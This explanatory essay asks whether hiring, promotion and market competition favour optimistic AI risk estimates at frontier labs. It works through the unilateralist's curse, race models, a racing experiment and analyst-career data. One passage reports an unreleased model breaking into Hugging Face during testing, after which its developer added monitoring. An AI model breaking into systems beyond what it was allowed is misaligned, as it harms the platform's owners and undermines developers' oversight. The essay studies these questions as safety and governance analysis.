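# Competitive selection for low risk estimates within and between AI labs

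## What does it mean to say that AI labs select for low risk estimates?

Competitive selection for low risk estimates is the hypothesis that hiring, promotion, resignation, funding and market competition all favour people and companies with low estimates of the dangers of AI. As a result, the people in charge of companies that build advanced AI would be more optimistic than the evidence warrants. This can happen without anyone lying or intending it. Suppose that two equally able managers, Ruth and Daniel, each lead the work on a new AI model. Ruth estimates a 1 in 100 chance that her model will cause a serious accident, and releases it on time. Daniel estimates a 1 in 10 chance for his, and asks for three more months of tests. Most likely neither model causes an accident, whichever manager's estimate is more accurate. At the end of the year Ruth has a product with paying customers and Daniel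 has a delay to explain, so the company promotes Ruth. If this happens often enough, people who think like Ruth will run the company, even though neither she nor Daniel has changed their mind.

### Who assesses the risk and who decides

AI labs, or frontier developers, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. These models might cause severe harm by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks, or by acting against their developers' intentions in ways the developers cannot stop. A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely and how severe such a harm is, given as a number or a grade such as "low".

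A lab usually sets out its approach in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it adopts when it finds them. The policy names capability thresholds, which call for stronger safeguards once the lab declares that a model has reached them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Labs wrote the early frameworks voluntarily, but GovAI writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

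In a risk report, a company assesses the overall risk from its models and gives its reasons for proceeding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) mostly uses grades. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "low" and severe unnoticed misalignment as "very unlikely".

The people who write such assessments are not the people who act on them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to train or release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026 the Financial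 Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), nobody disputes that the work is now divided by subject among senior staff in several teams.

A lab could therefore employ many worried assessors and still have unworried people at the top. The hypothesis depends more on who is selected for a few posts than on the average opinion of the staff.

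### Stated, held and acted-on estimates

The risk estimate that a person or company states can differ from the one they hold and from the one their decisions imply. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once gave his probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the campaigning site If Anyone Builds It, quotes him and argues that the labs' conduct doesn't match such statements. Anthropic has drawn a similar complaint. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the company raised more than $81 billion from investors on November 19 while warning of existential threats from AI. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up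 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Someone who inferred Anthropic's estimate from the share sale would get a different answer from someone who inferred it from the pause.

It is tempting to conclude that a company which goes ahead must privately think the risk small. A little algebra shows why this does not follow. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, in the leaders' view, if their company goes ahead, and *q* the chance if it stops while its rivals carry on. Let *b* be the largest added chance of catastrophe that the leaders would accept for the benefits they expect. They go ahead when

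*p* − *q* < *b*.

Leaders who put *p* at 1%, *q* at zero and *b* at 2% will go ahead because they think the danger is small. Leaders who put *p* at 20% and *q* at zero will also go ahead if their *b* is 25%, because they accept a danger they think is large. Their *b* is their risk tolerance, meaning how much risk they will take for a given benefit, which is distinct from how large they think the risk is. Leaders with no risk tolerance (*b* = 0) will still go ahead at a *p* of 20% if they put *q* at 22%, because they think stopping would make matters worse.

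That last line of reasoning concerns marginal risk, the risk one company adds given what its competitors are already doing. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Under the policy, when an argument of this kind plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must also approve the risk report. The reasoning often rests on the relative-safety belief that one's own company is safer than its rivals, so the world is safer if it leads. This may be true of a given lab, but it can't be true of them all. One commenter on Kovařík's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025), an essay on how firms can act against their staff's wishes, found it worrying that people at so many different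 AI companies believe it.

Competition may also change decisions without changing anyone's risk estimate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices varied with the state of the race, not with the level of risk or the participants' own attitudes to risk. Executives may not behave like players in an idealised game, so the result shows only that such an effect is possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all keep competition from reducing safety.

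A record of labs continuing to develop AI despite the risks is weak evidence that they select for low risk estimates. The same processes might instead select for high risk tolerance, or for the belief that one's own lab is safer than its competitors. This difference matters because better evidence about the danger might change the decisions of someone who underestimates it, but would do little to change the decisions of someone who already sees it clearly and accepts it.

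### Selection, incentive distortion and change of mind

Suppose the average risk estimate among a lab's senior staff falls from 10% to 5% over three years. One explanation is selection. Hiring, promotion, departures, funding or market success may have changed who makes the decisions, without any individual changing their view. Kovařík gives a toy case in which the true risk is 10%, people's beliefs about it vary at random, and a company hires those who think the risk is low enough to be acceptable. The company's employees then all sincerely underestimate the risk.

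Suppose nine candidates estimate the risk at 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 18%, and their average of 10% is correct. If only those with estimates of 8% or below take the job, the staff's average estimate is 5%, half the true figure. If candidates at 10% or above instead join half as often as the rest, the staff's average is about 8.5%. A weak filter like this has a modest effect, but a company that applies one at hiring and another at each promotion may end up with a large effect.

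Incentive distortion differs from selection in that the same people change what they say or conclude because one answer has worse consequences for them than another. The essay *Unconscious Economics* illustrates the difference with people who are paid per view for online videos. Some deliberately write sensational titles. Others don't plan to, but become more sensational by repeating whatever did well last time. Still others were always sensational, and they gain audience and influence without changing anything, which is selection. In a lab, an analyst might write "low" in a report because "moderate" would delay a launch. Another might win praise for calm reports and gradually come to see less danger. Both cases are distortion, and in the second, the estimate the analyst holds changes along with the one they state.

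People also lower their risk estimates when they see good evidence, such as when a safeguard survives a hard test or a feared capability fails to appear. This is a sincere change of mind, and a company whose staff grew less worried for this reason would give no cause for concern.

Telling the three apart requires following individuals. If the people who stayed all three years still give 10% in private, and the average fell because worried colleagues left and calmer ones arrived, the cause is selection. If the same people now give lower figures, their public answers can be compared with anonymous ones, and a gap suggests that they are shading their public estimates. The analyst who has drifted will show no gap. But if the analyst's estimate rises again after leaving the company and selling the shares, with no new evidence, the incentive probably caused the earlier drop. A change based on evidence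 should last after the person leaves the job, and outsiders with the same evidence and no stake should change their estimates in the same direction.

### The four conditions

Selection for low risk estimates can work only if estimates differ between people or firms. They seem to differ at AI labs, judging by the discussion under Kovařík's essay. A commenter called leogao, who works at OpenAI, guessed that the vast majority of staff there do not consider extinction from AI a serious possibility, although leaders of the field publicly warn of it.

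The differences must also persist, because if colleagues argued until they agreed, there would be no differences to select on. Another reader of the essay was puzzled that people who work together every day and see the same evidence could still disagree so much. Leogao found this unsurprising because for most people a job is just a job, few try to settle deep disagreements with co-workers, and a company that roughly doubles in size every year cannot keep everyone in agreement.

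Third, low estimates must help those who hold them to advance. This can happen even if a company only rewards something that tends to go with low estimates, such as shipping on time. The condition fails where caution is an advantage, for instance because customers or regulators punish unreliable products.

The fourth condition is that errors do not come to light soon enough to reverse the advantage. A weather forecaster who always underrates the chance of rain will lose credibility within weeks, but rare harms give much slower feedback. Suppose Daniel is right that each release carries a 1 in 10 chance of a serious accident. Ruth would still have about a 59% chance of making five releases without one. Her clean record would be only weak evidence that she was right, because five accident-free releases are only 1.6 times as likely on her estimate as on his. If the dispute were between 1 in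 1,000 and 1 in 100, the ratio would be about 1.05, which is almost no evidence.

The condition is even easier to meet for harms without precedent, since there are no past cases from which to work out a frequency. After a large enough catastrophe, there would also be no next round of promotions in which to correct the mistake. Ordinary commercial discipline fails here too because, as Kovařík observes, a company loses no more in purely financial terms by destroying the world than by going bankrupt.

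Smaller failures can do some of the correcting. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company then made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing, and began to rewrite its safety framework. These changes correct policy, but to undo selection, such an incident would also have to shift influence from people who had underestimated the model to people who had not.

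### The three levels

Selection could act on who joins and leaves a lab, on who gets promoted inside it, and on which company leads the industry.

Much of the filtering at entry may come from people worried about AI risk choosing to stay away. Leogao guesses that many of them refuse to join OpenAI, that others leave under stress, and that dismissals for such concerns hardly ever happen. Commenters on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* discuss the problem that labs may fill the same jobs with less worried candidates if worried ones stay away. Pay can also affect who joins. In *Who Opts In*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) found in both theory and experiment that incentives raise participation more among some people than others, which changes the mix of participants.

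A lab promotes from among the people who remain, as it did with Ruth and Daniel. Selection also happens between companies. A lab that thinks the danger is small can release sooner, attract customers and investors, and set the pace for the other labs. A related problem, the unilateralist's curse, arises when any one of several parties can act alone. The party that most underestimates the harm then tends to act.

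Selection within labs and selection between labs need not affect risk estimates in the same way. When worried staff leave one lab for a rival, they lower the average estimate at the first lab but raise it at the rival.

### What counts as too low

Whether the filter in the nine-candidate example produced a staff that underestimates the danger depends on the true risk from advanced AI, which nobody knows. The staff's average estimate was 5%, which is half the true risk if that risk is 10%, but correct if it is 5%. In the second case, the hypothesis would describe a company that had selected for accuracy. Comparing staff with outside critics does not settle the matter, because people who think the danger is great are more likely to become critics, so an opposite filter may have shaped that group.

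The workable standard is the evidence available when an estimate is made. An estimate is optimistic if it is lower than that evidence supports, whether or not harm follows. Applying this standard takes judgement, even when the question is only what a model can do. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI misjudged the model that broke into Hugging Face, but whether its estimate was optimistic in this sense depends on what the company's own tests had shown before the breach.

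## How can the least worried developer end up deciding for everyone?

When any one of several developers can act alone, the group can act on an optimistic estimate even if its members' estimates are correct on average. This can happen even if no company hires or promotes optimists.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, reportedly remarking that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and devastated large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a general problem and presents a simple model of it.

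Several agents are each considering the same initiative. Its true value is the same whoever undertakes it, and each agent's estimate equals that value plus a random error. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if its own estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative, and each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it positive, the chance that at least one acts is

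1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

With a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent makes this mistake about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes it is about 50%. Errors in the cautious direction are just as common but have no effect, because an agent who is too pessimistic still does nothing.

Bostrom and colleagues compare the curse to Condorcet's jury theorem. In their account of the theorem, the average of many independent judgements moves closer to the truth as the group grows. But in these situations the outcome depends on the highest judgement, which moves further from the truth as the group grows.

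### Five developers and a 10% risk

Suppose five developers could each release a kind of model that has a true 10% risk of catastrophe. They have the same risk tolerance, and each will release the model if it estimates the risk to be below 5%. If they knew the true risk, none of them would release it.

Their estimates vary around the true figure. This variation is easiest to measure in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A risk of 10% has log-odds of ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197, and a risk of 5% has log-odds of ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944. If the developers' estimates follow a normal distribution in log-odds, with a mean of −2.197 and a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of them will fall between 4% and 23%.

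A developer goes ahead if its error is below −2.944 + 2.197 = −0.747, which happens about 23% of the time with normally distributed errors. If the five developers' errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.7725<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.275, so at least one goes ahead about 72% of the time. With ten developers, the figure is 92%.

The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.163 standard deviations below the mean. The expected lowest log-odds are therefore −2.197 − 1.163 = −3.360, which corresponds to a risk of about 3.4%. The most optimistic developer's estimate is typically about a third of the true 10% risk, even though none of the five developers is biased.

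Real labs probably share many of their errors, because they read the same research, run similar tests and hire each other's staff. Suppose their errors correlate at 0.8. Each error then has a shared part with variance 0.8 and a private part with variance 0.2. The labs differ only in the private part, whose standard deviation is √0.2, or 0.447. On average, the lowest of the five estimates is now only 0.447 × 1.163 = 0.520 below the mean. The expected lowest log-odds are −2.717, which corresponds to a risk of about 6.2%.

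| | One developer | Five, independent errors | Five, errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one goes ahead | 23% | 72% | 40% |
| All go ahead | 23% | 0.06% | 9% |
| Risk at the expected lowest log-odds | 10% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| Average of the estimates (in log-odds) is below 5% | 23% | 5% | 21% |

When the labs' errors are correlated, one outlier is less likely to decide for everyone, but all the labs are more likely to go wrong together, and they lose much of the benefit of consulting one another. Five labs with independent errors could cut the chance of a mistake from 23% to 5% by averaging their estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging only cuts it to 21%, because the labs mostly share the same error.

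Selection inside labs would make all these figures worse. If hiring filters cut the typical risk estimate at every lab from 10% to 5%, each lab would go ahead half the time, and at least one of five independent labs would do so 97% of the time.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

A version of this problem occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Suppose that several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each estimates its value with some error. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so it tends to pay too much. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that every other participant may think the winner paid too much.

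Bostrom and colleagues think the two curses have the same structure but involve different motives. A bidder wants a bargain and bears the loss if the estimate was wrong, whereas the agents in their model want to do good and their mistakes affect everyone. An AI lab is somewhere in between, since it keeps much of the profit from a release while other people bear much of the risk. It may therefore release a system at a level of risk that the public would reject, even if its risk estimate is right.

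The same effect can arise within one organisation. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, because the choice favours overestimated options. If three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. A lab that picks the release plan with the lowest estimated risk from several should likewise expect the real risk to be higher than the estimate.

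The further apart the options' true values are, the less the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate. In the corrected simulation in Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), this expected disappointment falls from 0.85 for identical options to 0.54 when their true values are 1 apart, and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart, where the decision-maker picks the right option 98% of the time. Similarly, if some labs really are much safer than others, the lab with the lowest risk estimate may be the safest. Bostrom and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the value of the initiative does not depend on who undertakes it.

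### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers gain by going first, which they don't in the model of the unilateralist's curse. In the race, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

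A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

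*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lower the level of safety. A higher *μ* raises it, because when skill matters more, skimping on precautions buys less of an advantage. At *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose *s* = 0.2, and it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas with *μ* = 2, so the range of capability counts twice as much as the range of safety.

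| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Teams know only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Teams know everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting safety. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions when the runner-up is close behind. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers had almost no information about anyone's capability, including their own, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs now publish test results for each new model, which brings them closer to the more dangerous case in the bottom row, where everyone's capability is public.

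Adding teams can reduce the danger. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

### A race between teams that disagree about the danger

Every team in this model knows exactly how its precautions affect the risk, so the teams cut safety without underestimating the risk. The model can be extended to teams with different risk estimates. Armstrong and colleagues do not do this, so the results that follow are not their findings.

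Let a team believe that its chance of causing a disaster is *k*(1 − *s*), when it is really 1 − *s*. A team with *k* = 1 is accurate, and a team with *k* = ½ sees half the danger. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, neither of which knows anyone's capability. A team with this much enmity gets nothing from a rival's success. It therefore chooses the *s* that maximises

(chance of winning) × [1 − *k*(1 − *s*)].

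If both teams estimate the risk accurately, they both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If one team has *k* = ½ and each correctly predicts the other's choice, the optimistic team chooses a safety level of 0.53 and its accurate rival chooses 0.84. The optimistic team wins 64% of the time. It believes that winning carries a 24% risk of disaster, but the real risk is 47%. Across all races, including those the accurate team wins, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 36%.

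The optimistic team's lower safety directly causes most of that increase. The accurate team also becomes less careful, although its risk estimate has not changed, because it would now lose too often if it took full precautions. An outsider who saw only how the accurate team behaved might conclude that it had become more optimistic.

The size of the effect depends on how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. Even the optimistic team takes full precautions at *μ* = 4. At *μ* = 1, as in the original model, the chance of disaster is already 50% with two accurate teams.

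### How people behave in such a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han, describes an experiment in which people played a similar game for money. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

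Each player earned 1 unit for the round if both chose Safe, and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had moved furthest by the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

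At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would earn an average of 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would earn about 7. Yet players would be strongly tempted to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice breaks the tie and wins the whole prize, at a 10% risk of losing it.

On average, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no significant difference. They added the 10% group later, and its higher rate of Unsafe choices was statistically significant. Participants therefore responded somewhat to the level of risk, but even when the maximum risk was 90%, they chose Unsafe more than half the time.

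Before the race, participants also chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. This common measure of risk tolerance did not predict how often they chose Unsafe, but the opponent's last move did. For a participant who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048), but this result was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned the analyses of race position and opponents' moves in advance, and they caution against treating them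 as proof of cause and effect.

The instructions gave everyone the exact formula for the risk, so the experiment tested whether competition outweighs risk tolerance among people with the same information. It could not test whether people with the lowest risk estimates pull ahead. Each setback also affected only the player who caused it, whereas a catastrophe would harm everybody. Still, winners tended to have chosen Unsafe more often than losers, as expected when Unsafe moves are faster. A market that rewarded companies for winning would favour the less careful ones, whatever they believed about the danger. Promotion contests inside firms may work similarly.

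Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game, including versions with three to five players. Unsafe choices did not steadily rise or fall with the number of players, and the pattern varied by model. Some models recited the rules well but still lost track of the race, so the results are poor evidence about how companies would behave.

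### Does anyone need to underestimate the risk?

Some theorists argue that competition makes risk estimates almost irrelevant. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A catastrophe would harm the loser of the race as much as the winner. The harm therefore counts equally against deploying first and against waiting while a rival deploys, so it cancels out when a player compares the two. In the earlier condition for going ahead, *p* − *q* < *b*, this means that *p* and *q* are equal. A lab that estimates the danger at 50% would then behave like one that estimates it at 1%, and replacing its leaders with more worried ones would not change its decision.

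This result depends on the rival going ahead anyway and being just as dangerous. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide before a race has begun. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from an AI with the wrong aims is larger than the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments and finds that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest when the potential harm from a catastrophe outweighs the expected gain from racing. Risk estimates matter a great deal in these cases, because a leader with a low estimate will see no reason to hold back even if the others are willing.

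Which of these situations the labs are in may depend on the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that level, the expected value is positive. They also find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Selection for low estimates is therefore less necessary to explain why labs go ahead in a crowded industry.

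### How well the assumptions fit AI labs

Whether one developer can decide for everyone depends on the harm. A single lab could release a model that helps people make biological weapons, and the other labs could not undo that by being cautious. But a reckless lab that is two years behind cannot decide when the most capable models appear. Also, only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, whereas anyone with a ship could have taken rabbits to Australia. If only two developers could build the model in the worked example, the chance that at least one would go ahead would fall from 72% to 40%.

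The agents in the basic model also keep their estimates private, whereas labs publish safety frameworks and risk reports, and their leaders discuss the danger in public. If a lab learns that four competitors have looked at the same kind of AI model and held back, it has good reason to doubt its own lower estimate. In practice, the relative-safety belief may keep a lab from revising its estimate even when it knows what its rivals think.

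Finally, no one in the model can stop an agent that wants to act, but in practice a government can ban a release and a lab's board can refuse one. The curse is therefore strongest where a lab needs nobody's permission or can move to a country with looser rules. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that deferring to national laws can recreate the problem between nations, because the country with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it.

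### Remedies and the opposite problem

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in such situations make themselves less likely to act alone. The simplest of several methods they suggest is to share evidence and arguments before deciding, but people often still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share.

Agents can also correct for the curse on their own. An experienced bidder in an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth, knowing that the winner has probably overestimated it. Similarly, a developer can estimate the risk as if every other developer had judged it to be higher, because its own decision makes the difference only in that case. In the worked example, each of the five developers would have to lower its threshold from 5% to about 2.1% for the group to go ahead no more often than a single developer using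 5%. Smith and Winkler recommend a related correction for the optimizer's curse, which is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods before comparing them. Commercial pressure gives a company a reason not to make such corrections, and its rivals cannot easily check whether it has made them.

Another approach changes who decides without changing anyone's beliefs. The agents could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. In the worked example, a majority of five independent developers would wrongly approve the release about 8% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could agree on safety guidelines. They reached agreement at the Asilomar conference the following February.

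A similar agreement between AI labs has some support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities, and the leaders of other American AI companies soon voiced their support. The paper's model shows that such restraint could be fragile, because both firms can keep racing even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses going further and creating a single global project, so that developers who want to slow down need not fear being overtaken. Armstrong and colleagues also favour merging teams in most situations. A merged project would end the race, but nobody else could offset its leaders' errors.

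The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to undertake an initiative only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A vote limited to those who can act would leave them out and favour the optimists. In AI, people who thought the technology too dangerous to build had little reason to found a lab. A vote among the heads of frontier developers might remove the most extreme optimist's influence, but the group as a whole could still be too optimistic.

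Another objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues concede this and discuss the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would probably have objected. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this as the main lesson and treats unilateral action as generally beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues suggest instead that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount. The record of past mavericks is in any case a poor guide to actions that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because one failure could outweigh a long series of successes.

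The curse works in reverse when every member of a group has a veto, because the most worried member then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Suppose the true risk in the worked example were 2.4%, below the 5% that all five developers accept. Each developer would still have a 23% chance of wrongly estimating it above 5%, and if each had a veto, at least one would block the release 72% of the time. Mistakenly blocking a model that could speed up medical research or help defend computer networks could lead to deaths.

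AI labs can face both problems at once. A company that requires several bodies to approve a decision, as Anthropic sometimes does, gives extra weight to the most cautious of them. But the veto binds only that company. If five companies each have a strict approval process and a sixth has none, the sixth can still go ahead.

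## Do organisations promote the people who see the least risk?

The five developers in the worked example started with unbiased estimates and still went wrong as a group. A real company's estimates come from people it chose to hire and promote, and those choices may favour optimists. Economists have studied how optimism affects careers in other settings, including stockbroking, retail and large corporations.

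### A contest that rewards risk-taking

*Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models a company whose managers compete to become chief executive. Each manager chooses how risky a project to run. Nobody knows how able the managers are, so the board treats good results as a sign of ability and promotes the manager whose project turns out best. Some managers are overconfident, which here means that they trust their own information too much and so underestimate the risk of their projects. As a result, they take on more risk than they realise. A riskier project is more likely to turn out very well and also more likely to turn out very badly, but only a very good result wins the job.

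An example, not taken from the paper, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that Ruth, the unworried manager from the opening example, does underestimate risk, and competes with nine equally able colleagues. Each manager accepts a project whose results they expect to average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Ruth's colleagues estimate the standard deviation correctly, but Ruth sees only half of the real figure, so her project has a standard deviation of 2. If the results are normally distributed, Ruth comes first about 24% of the time, and each of her colleagues about 8.5% of the time. She is just as likely to come last as first, but when there is only one prize, coming last is no worse than coming second.

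Ruth keeps an advantage even if her gambles are bad for the company. If the extra risk lowers her average result by 0.5, she still wins 17% of the time, nearly twice as often as any one colleague.

The effect also builds up over several promotions. If one manager in ten is an optimist like Ruth, and every group of ten contains one of them, optimists make up 24% of the first round's winners. Suppose these winners compete in new groups of ten, each with two optimists, slightly fewer than the first round would supply on average. If the optimists' gambles don't lower their average results, optimists make up 43% of the second round's winners, compared with 10% of the original managers.

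A manager who estimated the risk accurately but minded it less would choose the same project as Ruth and win just as often, so the contest selects for high risk tolerance as much as for low risk estimates.

Goel and Thakor do not conclude that the board is making a mistake, because some overconfidence in a chief executive raises the value of the company. A chief executive whose wealth and reputation depend on one company may turn down risky projects that its shareholders would like, since they can spread their money over many companies. Some overconfidence offsets this caution. Too much lowers the company's value, and overconfident chief executives also gather too little information before they decide. In the model, the board therefore dismisses chief executives who are extremely overconfident or extremely diffident.

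The model thus puts an upper limit on optimism, but the limit depends on shareholders' interests. Shareholders can protect themselves against a failed product by owning shares in other companies, but not against a catastrophe that would hit all the companies at once.

People in real contests may also take less risk than standard theory predicts. In that theory, contestants for a single prize should take as much risk as they can. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites an experiment by Nieken (2010) in which participants did not choose the highest level of risk. This result is consistent with selection for low risk estimates and may even strengthen it. If all contestants took the maximum risk, someone who underestimated the risk would take no more than the others and so would have no advantage.

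### How brokerage houses rewarded optimistic forecasts

In Goel and Thakor's model, optimists win because they get better results. An employer might also reward the optimistic forecast itself, and there is good evidence of this from Wall Street. Brokerage houses earn commissions when investors buy shares, and some also earn fees for bringing companies' new shares to market, known as underwriting. Their analysts forecast companies' earnings, and a high forecast helps to sell the shares.

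Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they looked at moves between employers. Each year they used a magazine's poll of professional investors to class ten leading houses as high-status and the rest as low-status. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, 2.73% of those at low-status houses moved up in a typical year, and 7.77% of those at high-status houses moved down.

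Hong and Kubik then gave each analyst two scores, both averaged over three years. For accuracy, they ranked the analysts who covered the same company by the size of their errors. For optimism, they counted how often an analyst's forecast was higher than the average forecast of the others covering that company. They compared the analysts at each extreme with the rest, allowing for experience, employer, year and the number and type of companies covered. When estimating the effect of optimism, they also allowed for accuracy.

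| | Yearly chance of moving up | Yearly chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic tenth | 90% higher | 38% lower |
| Least optimistic tenth | 6% lower (not significant) | 10% higher (not significant) |
| Most accurate tenth | 41% higher | 32% lower (not significant) |
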